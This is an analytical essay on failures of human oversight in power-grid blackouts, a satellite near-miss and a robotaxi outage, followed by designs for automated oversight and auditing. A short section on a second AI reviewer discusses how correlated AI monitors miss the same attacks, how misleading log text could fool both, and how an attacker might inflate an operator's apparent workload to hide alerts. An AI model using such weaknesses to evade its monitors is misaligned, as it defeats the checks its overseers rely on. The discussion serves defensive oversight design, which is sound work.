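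### A quiet control room in Ohio

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people, and some places had no power for four days. It began in the territory of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, whose operators relied on software to raise an alarm when equipment changed state or a measurement passed its limit. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The software then stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes the fault as a bug in about four million lines of code.

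| Time | Power grid | FirstEnergy's staff |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Voltages are falling, but all major lines nearby still work | The alarms stop and nobody notices |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line cuts out and reconnects | No alarm appears |
| 14:41–14:54 | | The main server fails, then its backup. Automatic pages reach the computer staff, who don't tell the operators |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line fails | No alarm appears |
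| 15:08 | | Computer staff restart the main server and believe they have fixed it, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line fails | No alarm appears |
| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line fails for good | No alarm appears |
| 15:42 | Smaller lines are failing | An operator tells the computer staff that nothing is updating |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis–Star line fails | Nobody can now stop the blackout from spreading |

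The three major lines that failed between 15:05 and 15:41 had touched overgrown trees while carrying less than their emergency limits. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines. After Sammis–Star failed, the grid broke apart within minutes.

The rest of FirstEnergy's computer system kept collecting mostly accurate measurements and sending them to neighbouring control rooms. FirstEnergy's operators could have found the failed lines by paging through many separate displays, but they had no reason to look because the lack of alarms suggested that nothing was wrong. Bainbridge had warned twenty years earlier that somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. FirstEnergy had no alarm to signal that failure, and no wall map like those many control rooms use to show the state of every major line.

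A long silence can suggest that the alarm system has failed, but only in a control room where alarms are frequent. If alarms arrive at random and average one every ten minutes, an hour without any will occur by chance about once in 400 hours. If they average one every two hours, most hours will be silent. A test signal sent through the whole alarm system every minute would reveal a failure almost at once in either room.

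People outside the control room also reported signs of trouble. At 14:32, American Electric Power, a neighbouring utility, telephoned about the brief failure of the Star–South Canton line, which the two companies shared. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. American Electric Power called again at 15:19 with confirmation from equipment at the site, but was told that there was no problem because no alarm had come in. From 15:35, the operator of a nuclear plant called three times about voltage spikes and warned that the plant was close to shutting down, and one of FirstEnergy's operators guessed that the trouble was "somebody else's problem".

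Dismissing the first call may have been reasonable. Suppose that 19 out of 20 such reports are right, and that the alarm system misses 6 in every 1,000 real line failures. Of 1,000 reports, 950 would be right, and the alarm system would miss about 6 of those failures. The other 50 reports would be mistaken and would also have no alarm. A report without an alarm would therefore have only about a 10 per cent chance of being right. If a second, independent caller is 19 times as likely to report a real failure as an imaginary one, the chance rises to 68 per cent. A third such call raises it to 98 per cent.

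These invented numbers illustrate why the operators needed to share information about their calls. The task force found that they rarely did. They worked in separate rooms, kept separate handwritten logs and had no set procedure for shift handovers. The control room as a whole had enough information to doubt the alarms, but someone who knew of only one call could reasonably trust them. The computer staff knew that the servers had failed but not that the alarms were still frozen.

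The Midwest ISO, which coordinated the region's grids, was supposed to catch what FirstEnergy missed. Its software calculated the state of the grid and predicted which lines would overload if another one failed. At midday, an analyst turned off the software's automatic schedule to fix a problem, forgot to turn it back on and went to lunch. Further faults kept the software from working properly until 16:04. The Midwest ISO's alarms registered some of FirstEnergy's failures, but each alarm named a circuit breaker rather than a line, so someone had to look up what it meant, and the operators missed the failures.

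In the first hour and a half, the operators had no alarms, so supervising the network required continuous attention. Someone would have had to scan display after display for hours, and nobody knew this had become necessary. Volume and speed don't explain what went wrong in this period, because the operators weren't facing a flood of alarms and an hour passed between the loss of Harding–Chamberlin and the loss of Sammis–Star.

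The investigators calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 would have prevented the wider blackout. FirstEnergy had no automatic system to do this and could disconnect few customers remotely, so its plans relied on sending people to operate switches. An operator reported the computer problem at 15:42, leaving 24 minutes to act. If FirstEnergy had started at 15:19, after the neighbour's second call, it would have had nearly twice as long.

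The task force made 46 recommendations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, the most prominent was to replace voluntary reliability guidelines with mandatory rules. ACHR News (2004) also lists better training and certification for grid operators. FirstEnergy's operators had learned on the job and never practised a major emergency in a simulator.

### The message that SpaceX did not see

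A silent failure also occurred in the first widely publicised encounter between an ESA satellite and Starlink. In late August 2019, SpaceX was lowering the satellite Starlink 44 to test how it would remove satellites from orbit. The descent took Starlink 44 through the altitude of Aeolus, an ESA satellite that measured winds.

*ESA Urges Automated Satellite Collision Avoidance Systems After Aeolus/Starlink Maneuver*, a news report published the day after the encounter, gives the timeline. On Wednesday 28 August, ESA contacted SpaceX, which said it had no plans to move its satellite. The probability of collision was then about 1 in 50,000. On Thursday the probability rose above ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000, and ESA began preparing a manoeuvre. By Sunday it was about 1 in 1,000. On Monday morning, Aeolus fired its thrusters three times to climb about 350 metres. GeekWire reported that the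 last burn ended less than an hour before the encounter predicted for 11:02 GMT.

In a statement printed in full in *ESA Urges Automated Satellite Collision Avoidance Systems After Aeolus/Starlink Maneuver*, SpaceX said that it and ESA had agreed on Wednesday that no manoeuvre was necessary. New tracking data then raised the collision probability, but a bug in SpaceX's on-call paging system kept its operator from seeing the messages that followed. SpaceX said that if the operator had seen them, the company would have worked out with ESA which satellite should move. The statement describes the final risk as "more than 1 in 10k", but its figure of 0.00169 is about 1 in 590.

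ESA's account is consistent with this and less alarming than some of the headlines. ESA said the early contact was useful because it could plan its manoeuvre knowing that Starlink 44 would stay on its predicted path. Holger Krag, ESA's head of space safety, said nobody was at fault.

SpaceX's operator had a light workload, with one encounter to consider over about four days and no screen to watch. As in Ohio, the operator could not tell whether nothing had changed or messages were not getting through.

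The paging fault did little harm because SpaceX had already told ESA that it would not move its satellite, so the satellite did what ESA expected even when SpaceX did not reply. If SpaceX had instead promised to move the satellite when the risk passed 1 in 10,000, ESA might have waited for a manoeuvre that nobody at SpaceX knew was needed. An arrangement that depends on a reply should therefore include a deadline after which the other party stops waiting and acts.

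ESA also monitored the risk itself and could move its own satellite, so it didn't need SpaceX's help to protect Aeolus. Human operators handled this encounter, but it took them days of preparation. ESA had made only 28 avoidance manoeuvres in 2018, mostly to avoid debris and dead satellites. It called the process for avoiding collisions between two working satellites "largely manual and ad hoc" and proposed automating everything from estimating the risk to choosing the manoeuvre. Krag also wanted traffic rules and clear communication protocols. SpaceX said it would correct the paging fault.

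No independent body published an investigation comparable to those of the blackouts. The two accounts agree on the main facts, but SpaceX's statement gives no details of the bug, such as how long it had existed or whether it had hidden other messages.

### Spain and Portugal: two hours, then 24 seconds

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators to investigate. The panel concluded that the blackout had no single cause and was the first in Europe to result from voltage that was too high.

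Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Power stations can absorb it, and so can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect when the voltage is too high. If the voltage rises too far, protective devices disconnect power stations to prevent damage. Any reactive power those stations were absorbing then stays on the grid, so the voltage rises further and more stations disconnect.

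ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) and *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) give the timing of most of the stages below. The oscillation times come from Power Peak Digest.

| Stage | Time available | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Evening of 27 April to the next morning | Hours | After a power station in the south became unavailable, the Spanish operator replaced it overnight but judged a replacement unnecessary for the rest of 28 April |
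| 10:30 to 12:03, as the voltage began to vary | About 90 minutes | Connect or disconnect lines and reactors |
| 12:03 to 12:32, with two periods of oscillation | About half an hour | Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure and damped the oscillations |
| 12:32 to 12:32:57, as the voltage rose | Under a minute | Reconnecting reactors by hand took too long |
| 12:32:57 to 12:33:21, as power stations disconnected | 24 seconds | Nothing that could have stopped it |

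In the half hour before the blackout, the operators responded to oscillations by connecting extra lines, reducing the flow of power between Spain and France, and changing how the direct-current link between the two countries worked. These measures stopped the oscillations but also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage, though it was still within the permitted range.

Spain's operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage dropped during the oscillations. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of the country's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Connecting the rest might have helped, but the operators had to do this by hand, and the voltage rose faster than they could complete the procedure.

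The first major disconnection, in Granada, removed 355 megawatts of generation at 12:32:57. Nineteen seconds later, another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz, followed within about a second by 928 megawatts across five provinces. By 12:33:19 the peninsula's grid was losing synchronization with the rest of Europe's, and two seconds after that it lost its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco. An operator who noticed the Granada disconnection immediately would have had 19 seconds to understand it, choose a response and carry it out before the next one.

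Spain and Portugal both had automatic systems designed to cut off customers when there was too little generation. These systems were fast enough and worked as intended, but they couldn't stop a collapse that began with high voltage. Cutting off customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

Equipment that reacts quickly to voltage could have helped much earlier. Most wind and solar plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of voltage. Some conventional power stations absorbed less than their reference level. Several plants also disconnected too readily. In Granada, a transformer's protection activated when the voltage on the transmission side was 417.9 kilovolts, well below Spain's upper limit of 435.

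The final report makes 23 recommendations, 13 of them directly linked to the causes, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). They cover how power stations control voltage, the settings that make them disconnect, and emergency systems that can handle fast voltage changes. Enlit World adds that grid operators should keep enough fast-acting reactive power in reserve and set their alarms to suit rapid changes. Most of these proposals concern preparation and automatic equipment, which makes sense because people had 24 seconds to respond to the failure.

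Responsibility for the blackout remains in dispute. Red Eléctrica (2026), which runs the Spanish grid, says that the final report shows no cause attributable to it and that it followed the rules throughout. Giorgi (2025) wrote in *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout* that a June 2025 Spanish government report had pointed to planning failures and insufficient voltage control. Red Eléctrica's claim is plausible if a cause means a broken rule, but the panel's list of causes includes the manual switching of reactors, which is part of how the grid was run. The panel's purpose was technical, and it left liability to the national authorities.

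### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025) reports that the outage began at about 13:09 and affected 130,000 customers. Hundreds of traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis were soon standing in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

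Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, attributes the problem to a backlog of requests for human confirmation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm before crossing. So many cars requested confirmation at once that some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it was starting out, and they had caused no comparable trouble in smaller power cuts.

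City officials were urging residents to stay off the streets, so Waymo paused the service. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

This human-in-the-loop system failed because of the volume of requests, though each request may have been quite easy to answer. Waymo presumably made its cars wait for an answer by default because waiting is less dangerous than driving into a junction the car has misunderstood. But a stopped car blocks other traffic. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order. When remote assistance handles each car separately, nobody can see that order.

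Waymo says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but it doesn't give the number of requests, the length of the delays or the number of people answering. This makes the figure hard to interpret, because Waymo could report the same 7,000 crossings even if another 70 attempts had each ended with a stranded car blocking a street.

The queue may not be the whole explanation either. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, and warned of the danger when robotaxis lose contact with the people who assist them. Waymo's account doesn't mention a network outage. More staff could shorten a queue, but they couldn't answer a car that had no signal.

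Waymo's main remedy would help with both problems. It began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out, and it promised to revise its emergency procedures. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026 that the software update was still rolling out. Cars that request fewer checks will also get fewer corrections. Waymo gave no figure for how often a person's answer differed from what the car would have done by itself, so it is unclear whether reducing the checks is worthwhile.

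### How much time people actually had

An emergency can last an hour and still leave an operator no useful time. A rough way to compare the cases is:

time to spare = time until it is too late − time until somebody understands − time the action takes

| Case | Until it was too late | Until somebody understood | Time the action took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, from the first major line failure | 60 minutes | At least 36 minutes | Unknown, but many switches needed a person on site |
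| Aeolus, from crossing ESA's threshold | About four days | Under a day at ESA, never at SpaceX | Up to four days, including preparation |
| Spain, from the Granada disconnection | 24 seconds at most | Unknown | Longer than the time available |
| San Francisco, for each waiting car | Perhaps a minute or two before it held up traffic | Delayed by the queue | Probably short |

More operators would have helped most in San Francisco but not at all in the last 24 seconds in Spain. In Ohio, a working alarm would have gained more time than faster operators would have. Calling every case a failure of human oversight would hide these differences.

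The table also shows that the time available to respond can shrink during an emergency. Operators in Spain and Portugal had two hours to influence the voltage before a period of less than a minute when they no longer could. Grid operators therefore have to act while measurements are still within their limits, when problems are least obvious.

None of the cases is a clear example of the vigilance decrement, because nobody reported an operator missing a visible warning after hours on watch. This is only weak evidence that such lapses are rare, since control rooms log commands, calls and alarms, but not what an operator was looking at. The operators who missed the alarms at the Midwest ISO may have been inattentive, busy or unable to tell what the alarms meant.

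Human intervention helped in some cases. ESA moved Aeolus, and the Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations, although this contributed to the later rise in voltage. American Electric Power noticed trouble on the Ohio grid before FirstEnergy did, but it couldn't cut off FirstEnergy's customers, so it asked for a 350-megawatt reduction in power trading. The request was unusually large, so the people handling it stopped to check why it was needed, and the line failed within minutes. Investigators later found that the reduction would hardly have helped. An observer who spots a problem also needs the authority and the means to correct it, as ESA had with its own satellite.

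### What investigations cannot show

The operator who answered the 14:32 call in Ohio didn't know that it mattered, as a reader of the timeline does, and had presumably taken other calls that day that came to nothing. Even the neighbouring utility, after confirming the event, decided at 15:20 to treat the readings from its own equipment as a "fluke". Knowing the outcome makes warnings look clearer, and the people who missed them more careless, than they seemed at the time, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias.

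Cutting off customers also looks like an easier decision in hindsight. The blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts of demand, about 41 times the 1,500 megawatts that FirstEnergy could have shed. If the harm depends only on the amount of power lost, shedding 1,500 megawatts would have been worthwhile once the chance of a full blackout passed about 2.5 per cent. But nobody in the control room had worked out that one more failed line could black out much of the north-east. The operators would have seen a choice between certainly cutting off many customers in Ohio and perhaps overloading a line.

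Investigators must also decide where to stop looking for causes. NERC, the council that set North America's reliability guidelines, refused to count "the alarm processor failed" as a cause in its report *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). It looked for the decisions by people and organisations that had let the failure matter. This is useful for preventing another blackout, but NERC chose to trace the causes back that far, and almost any mechanical fault can be traced to somebody's decision. Krag blamed the Aeolus case on the absence of rules. Both approaches are defensible, and they would produce very different statistics on how often human error causes accidents.

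Much of the evidence comes from organisations with a stake in the findings. FirstEnergy analysed why its own alarm software had stalled, and SpaceX and Waymo described their own failures. In the Iberian investigation, the panel had serious difficulty getting good data from several Spanish power companies. Iberdrola and Endesa, two large Spanish electricity companies, sponsored a separate technical study, EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). Companies have more reason to pay for analysis when regulators may penalise them.

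The most serious limitation is that investigators study days that ended badly, so they can find weaknesses but can't learn how often the same weaknesses do no harm. A study for the task force found that FirstEnergy's tree trimming was in line with common industry practice, so other utilities took similar risks that summer without starting a blackout. To find out how much a missing alarm check or a separate logbook adds to the danger, researchers would have to compare control rooms with and without these weaknesses, including those where nothing went wrong.

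The Aeolus case shows how easily a failure can go unreported. The collision probability was 1 in 590, so the satellites would almost certainly have missed each other even if nobody had acted. If ESA had not announced its manoeuvre, few people outside the two organisations might ever have heard of SpaceX's paging fault. Other operators may have had similar faults during encounters that attracted no attention.

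FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before. One employee told the investigators that the alarms were often slow to update or stopped working completely, and that the failure on 14 August didn't surprise him. A record of those earlier failures, including how long the operators took to notice each one, would have been a better measure of their supervision than the single afternoon of the blackout.

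## Designs for automated oversight and the evidence for each

FirstEnergy's operators worked for 88 minutes without working alarms before one of them reported that nothing was updating. A simple addition to the alarm system could have cut that time to a few minutes. Other designs reduce the number of decisions people have to make or give them more time to make them.

### A signal that the monitor is alive

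A program outside the alarm system creates an artificial fault every minute, such as an open breaker on a line that doesn't exist. The fault passes through the same software as a real one and should reach the control room, where a separate timer sounds a buzzer if it doesn't arrive. Engineers call a regular signal like this a heartbeat. It helps keep monitoring continuous, because operators no longer have to watch for an alarm system that has stopped without warning.

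If one test signal in 10,000 went missing by chance, a timer that reacted to every loss would sound about once a week, and operators might learn to ignore it. A timer that waited for two losses in a row would hardly ever sound by mistake, and would still sound within two or three minutes if the alarm system failed.

A heartbeat tests only the parts of the system it passes through. A signal that only confirmed FirstEnergy's server was running would have missed the frozen alarms. SpaceX's paging fault affected the last step, so a useful test would have had to reach the operator's phone. Heartbeats would probably have revealed failures like these early, and the evidence for using heartbeats comes from such cases rather than from trials comparing control rooms with and without them.

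### Acting inside an operating envelope

When there is no time to ask a person, a system can act within limits that people set in advance, called an operating envelope. Just before a command takes effect, a separate checker blocks or changes it if it would break a limit. This helps with both speed and volume because nobody has to approve each action.

Oliveira, Lourenço and colleagues, in *A Modular and Scalable Collision Avoidance System for Enhanced Satellite Autonomy*, describe how satellites could take over collision avoidance in stages. In the first stage, people on the ground design and upload a manoeuvre, and the satellite only decides whether it is still necessary, using its latest position estimate. In the next, people upload several manoeuvres and the satellite combines them. In the last, the satellite calculates the risk and designs the manoeuvre itself, using a small catalogue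 of nearby objects regularly updated from the ground.

They left out an arrangement in which the satellite plans a manoeuvre and people on the ground confirm or override it. They argue that if a satellite has to wait for the ground, the delay and cost are nearly the same as if people had done all the work. The satellite may have to wait for a chance to communicate, and people need time to process the data and decide.

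This is a good argument against requiring approval for each manoeuvre, but a weaker one against a veto. A satellite that goes ahead unless somebody objects loses no time, although someone still has to examine every plan for the veto to be effective. The results that Oliveira and colleagues presented in 2025 were preliminary. Starlink provides better evidence that a large fleet can work this way.

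An envelope fails in an emergency that its designers didn't plan for. The designers of Spain's automatic systems, for example, didn't plan for high voltage. Limits on individual machines can also be wrong for the network as a whole. Spanish power stations disconnected to protect their own equipment, and together the disconnections brought down the grid. A fleet therefore needs limits both on each machine and on how many machines may take the same action at once.

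The checker can also share the planner's mistakes. Suppose planning software issues one unsafe command in every 1,000, and a checker misses 1 per cent of these. If their mistakes were independent, one command in 100,000 would be unsafe and get through. But if a tenth of the unsafe commands came from a faulty position reading that the checker also used, it would pass all of those, and the rate would rise to about one in 9,200. Giving the checker its own measurements could therefore prevent more unsafe commands than improving its rules.

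### A safe default when nobody answers

A system that requests approval needs a rule for what to do if no answer comes. In Besanson's example, the software rejects a purchase order after ten minutes without an answer. A satellite that can't resolve a fault enters safe mode. A good default reduces the need for a fast answer, because a late one wastes some time or money but doesn't cause an accident.

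Waiting is the better default if:

chance that the action is wrong × cost of a wrong action > cost of waiting

If a wrong action does 100 times as much harm as waiting, a machine should wait whenever the chance of error is above 1 per cent. But waiting can do more harm when many machines do it at once. Hundreds of driverless cars that stop together can block a city, whereas one stopped at a junction delays only a few people. If the harm from waiting rises tenfold for each car, the car should wait only if the chance of error is above 10 per cent. Engineers can check for this problem by simulating every machine in the fleet waiting at the same time.

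A default is more useful if others know about it in advance, as ESA did with Starlink 44. But an attacker might exploit a default by sending a flood of false requests to force a whole fleet to stop.

### Escalating only the exceptions

Software can handle routine cases and pass one to a person only when it falls outside the operating envelope or the software's confidence is low. ESA handles collision warnings roughly this way. This is the most direct way to reduce the number of cases people must review, and it may also help them find errors, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. If software makes 1,000 decisions, 10 of them wrong, and escalates 50 that include 6 of the wrong ones, errors make up 12 per cent of what reviewers see instead of 1 per cent.

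However, reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the errors they see would correct about five and leave another five. Even perfect reviewers would leave four, because those decisions would never reach them. A rule that escalates only uncertain cases will miss the software's worst mistakes, which are the ones it makes with high confidence.

### Grouping alerts with one cause

Software can combine alerts that probably have the same cause, rather than hide them. The simplest way is to group alerts that arrive close together. A better way is to use a map of the network. When a power line fails, for example, the software can group the overload alerts from lines that would have taken on its current. The operator then sees 40 alerts as one problem. The break-in at the Illinois centre shows how much reading this could save.

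Grouping alerts can hide a second fault. If unrelated alerts arrive at random and average one every ten minutes, a 30-second window after a line failure will include at least one about 5 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for a ten-minute window. Grouping only alerts from connected equipment reduces the problem, but can also separate alerts whose shared cause is missing from the network map, such as a software bug in unconnected equipment. Operators should therefore be able to open a group and see every alert in it.

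### A second AI reviewer

A second AI system can review far more decisions than people can, and it does not get bored. In Anthropic's test, an automatic check blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did. This result is encouraging, but the second system's overall accuracy can be misleading, so an organisation needs to know how many of the first system's mistakes it catches.

The share of errors that get past both is:

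joint miss rate = first system's miss rate × second system's miss rate on the errors the first one missed

If two monitoring systems each miss 10 per cent of attacks and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1 per cent. If the second system misses half of the attacks that got past the first, together they miss 5 per cent, although the second may still miss only 10 per cent of all attacks. Two systems that learned from similar data or read the same incomplete logs may well miss the same attacks. One piece of misleading text in a log could also fool both.

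Using a model from another company might help, but doesn't guarantee independence. In the earlier test on security alerts, separate agents that challenged each verdict did much better than a model that reviewed its own, though the attacks were easy to catch. As with pairs of human monitors, adding a reviewer is worthwhile only if it catches what the first one misses, so an organisation needs plenty of cases that the first one got wrong to test the second properly. If the first system misses 10 per cent of attacks, finding 100 such cases takes about 1,000 known attacks.

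### Routing work by how busy the operator is

Most systems that escalate exceptions treat the human reviewer as equally capable at all times. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes taking the operator's workload into account. Its setting is a submarine, where a technician responsible for the combat control system would also watch for cyber attacks on nearly a thousand connected devices. The display might list a serious break-in next to a notice about an outdated printer. Some alerts come from faults the crew can't fix at sea, and others never clear.

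The proposed system estimates the risk of each alert from factors that include the AI's confidence in its analysis and the length of its chain of reasoning. It estimates the operators' workload from data the submarine already records, so nobody has to wear sensors. It rates workload as high when there is a torpedo in the water, or when the submarine is at periscope depth, is tracking more than 15 other vessels, or has manoeuvred at least three times in the past hour. It rates workload as low in deep water and during training exercises.

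The system then chooses one of four levels of review. At the lowest, the AI handles the alert and records what it did. At the second, the operator spot-checks only the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning, and at the third, the operator fully reviews the reasoning. The highest sends the case to specialists on shore, which is possible only when the submarine can communicate. As an invented example, suppose a spot check takes one minute and a full review takes ten. An operator with 30 spare minutes in an hour could do two full reviews and ten spot checks. With six spare minutes, the operator could do six spot checks, and the AI would have to handle everything else.

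Conklin and colleagues estimate exposure to attack separately from workload, because a system that considered only workload might show the crew less when an intrusion could do the most damage. When the submarine is communicating with the outside, more alerts reach the operator, and a high workload holds back only those of low value. If the crew is dodging a torpedo with no outside connection, the system can safely hold back most minor alerts. When workload and exposure are both high, what happens to an alert depends on how important it is and whether anyone on shore can help.

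The workload estimate could be wrong. It describes the whole control room, so it could be high while the technician is idle, or low while the technician is busy. Conklin and colleagues include the number of alerts among the inputs to operator capacity, but warn that an attacker may be able to influence that number. An attacker who could make the operator look overloaded might cause the system to hide more alerts.

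They also want the system to keep a record of every alert the AI handled, for later audit, and to send people a regular sample to review. They expect this sampling to prevent complacency, partly by making the automation's reliability vary. But reviewing a random sample doesn't change how often the automation is right. Planting errors would be closer to the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, where people caught more failures when reliability varied.

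This architecture is untested. Conklin and colleagues call their central claim, that data about the surroundings can predict how well people review, a hypothesis, and say their workload rules still need calibrating. A fair test would compare their system with one that uses only the AI's confidence, giving reviewers the same amount of time with each. Conklin and colleagues suggest the idea could also suit satellite operations. A solar storm would be a demanding test there because it raises both the operators' workload and the number of decisions that need their attention.

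### Sharing out 60 reviews among 1,000 decisions

In a hypothetical satellite fleet, software makes 1,000 decisions a day and staff can carefully review 60 of them. Sorting the decisions by how long they can wait and whether anyone can undo them would be more useful than reviewing the first 60 to arrive, because staff would then spend most of their time on trivial ones.

| Type of decision | Per day | Who decides | Reviews |
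|---|---|---|---|
| Due within a minute, easy to undo (switching off a hot instrument) | 200 | Software | Random audit |
| Due within a minute, hard to undo (permanently disconnecting a failing battery) | 10 | Software, within stricter limits | 10, the next day |
| Can wait for hours, easy to undo (moving a transmission to another ground station) | 770 | Software | Random audit |
| Can wait for hours, hard to undo (using a lot of fuel to change orbit) | 20 | A person | 20, beforehand |

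This leaves 30 reviews for a random audit of the 970 decisions that are easy to undo.

The ten fast, permanent decisions are the hardest to supervise. A person can't reliably approve a battery disconnection within a minute at three in the morning, so engineers have to make the important judgement earlier, when they set the limits. A review the next day can't restore the battery, but it may show that the limits are wrong before another satellite loses one.

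The 20 approvals and 10 next-day reviews take up half of the available time. Audits have no deadline, so on a busy day reviewers can postpone them and handle up to 60 cases that are more urgent. The software should still select that day's audit sample, and reviewers should catch up later. If they skipped audits on busy days, they would never check the decisions made under the most pressure. If a solar storm produced 100 orbit changes that needed approval, the fleet would need a safe default for at least 40 of them, even with audits postponed.

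### What a random audit can reveal

Suppose that 1 per cent of the 970 decisions are wrong, or about ten a day. The chance that a random audit of 30 cases contains none of them is:

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

The audit would therefore find no errors about 74 per cent of the time, even if the reviewers recognised every error they saw. Larger audits are more informative.

| True error rate | Chance of no errors in 30 cases | Chance of no errors in 300 cases |
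|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 74% |
| 1% | 74% | 5% |
| 5% | 21% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | 4% | Under 0.1% |

If an audit of 30 cases finds no errors, a manager can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 10 per cent. Ten daily audits would cover 300 cases, but if reviewers found three errors among them, the true rate could still plausibly be from about 0.2 to 3 per cent. If a fleet's software changes every week, reviewers may never audit enough cases from one version to measure a 1 per cent error rate well.

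Reviewers also miss errors. If they recognise only 60 per cent of them, the chance that an audit of 30 decisions finds nothing rises from 74 to 83 per cent. An organisation can measure how many errors reviewers catch by adding test cases that contain known errors. Two test cases a day would give 60 in a month, enough to measure a detection rate of around 80 per cent to within about 10 percentage points. If reviewers found real errors in 1 per cent of audited decisions but caught only 60 per cent of the planted ones, the real error rate would be nearer 1.7 per cent.

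Planted cases also give reviewers something to find, which could help on a job where real errors are rare. But they must look like real ones, because reviewers who learn to recognise the tests will seem better than they are. They also need a safeguard that keeps a planted command from reaching a satellite, even if a reviewer approves it. They show only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

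An organisation that mainly wants to find errors could audit the riskiest decisions instead of a random sample. If the riskiest tenth contained half of all errors, reviewing 30 of those decisions a day would find at least one error on about four days in five, compared with one day in four for the random audit. The organisation would still need some random reviews to check whether it had judged risk correctly, because the targeted reviews would not cover the other nine tenths.

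### The case for keeping human approval

Some people would object to the worked example because a person approves only 20 of the 1,000 decisions. One reason to want more human approvals is that somebody should have to answer for harm a machine causes, and a person who approved the action is an obvious candidate.

The control this requires is called meaningful human control, a term from the debate about autonomous weapons. According to Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, and it became a central theme in United Nations discussions the following year. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later based an account of it on a theory of moral responsibility. The theory requires that the process that produces an action respond to reasons for and against it, and that the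 person own that process rather than merely be present when it runs.

A controller who approves 400 requests an hour without reading them fails the first condition, because a good reason to refuse a request would not change the decision. Engineers who test a satellite's operating envelope for months, accept responsibility for it and change it when the evidence changes could meet both conditions, even though nobody approves the individual manoeuvres. Liu and Xu accept that people can remain responsible for a system without constantly operating it, as long as somebody defines their roles and enables them to fulfil those roles.

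People can also handle unusual situations better than software that follows fixed rules, as ESA's staff did with Sentinel-1B and Cluster. In both cases, though, they had time to think and a clear view of the problem. Having to approve or reject every routine manoeuvre wouldn't have given them either, and could have left them too busy to notice what was unusual.

The remaining reason is legitimacy, because people may reasonably object if software alone chooses which districts lose power, even if it chooses efficiently. But approval by an operator with 20 seconds to act adds little legitimacy. The affected public would have more say if regulators debated and published the order in which districts lose power beforehand, and someone reviewed each use of it afterwards.

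Nominal approval therefore provides little of what its supporters want, and it can leave an operator to take the blame for decisions that nobody could have reviewed. This is an argument for having operators approve fewer decisions and review each one properly. For the fleet's 20 slow, permanent decisions a day, real approval seems well worth the time.

Liu and Xu suggest a similar division by risk, in which AI could make low-risk decisions alone and suggest moderate-risk decisions under human supervision, while people would make the final decision when the risk is high. Leaving the final decision to people works for surgery or a satellite's retirement, but not for a high-risk decision due within seconds, so the worked example also sorts decisions by deadline. Liu and Xu acknowledge that meaningful human control still has no universally accepted definition and that people disagree about how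 to put it into practice.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design the AI systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse its decisions, and stop it in a safe state. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

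Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness may not help much, since telling Skitka's participants to verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference.

The strictest rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Separate checks are sensible because people readily rely on a partner. But the rule doesn't apply to power grids or other infrastructure.

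The Act treats AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes this category as narrow under the draft guidelines, because a system must meet several conditions at once. Satellite collision avoidance probably falls outside it, because the Act takes its list of digital infrastructure from a European Union directive that treats space as a separate sector.

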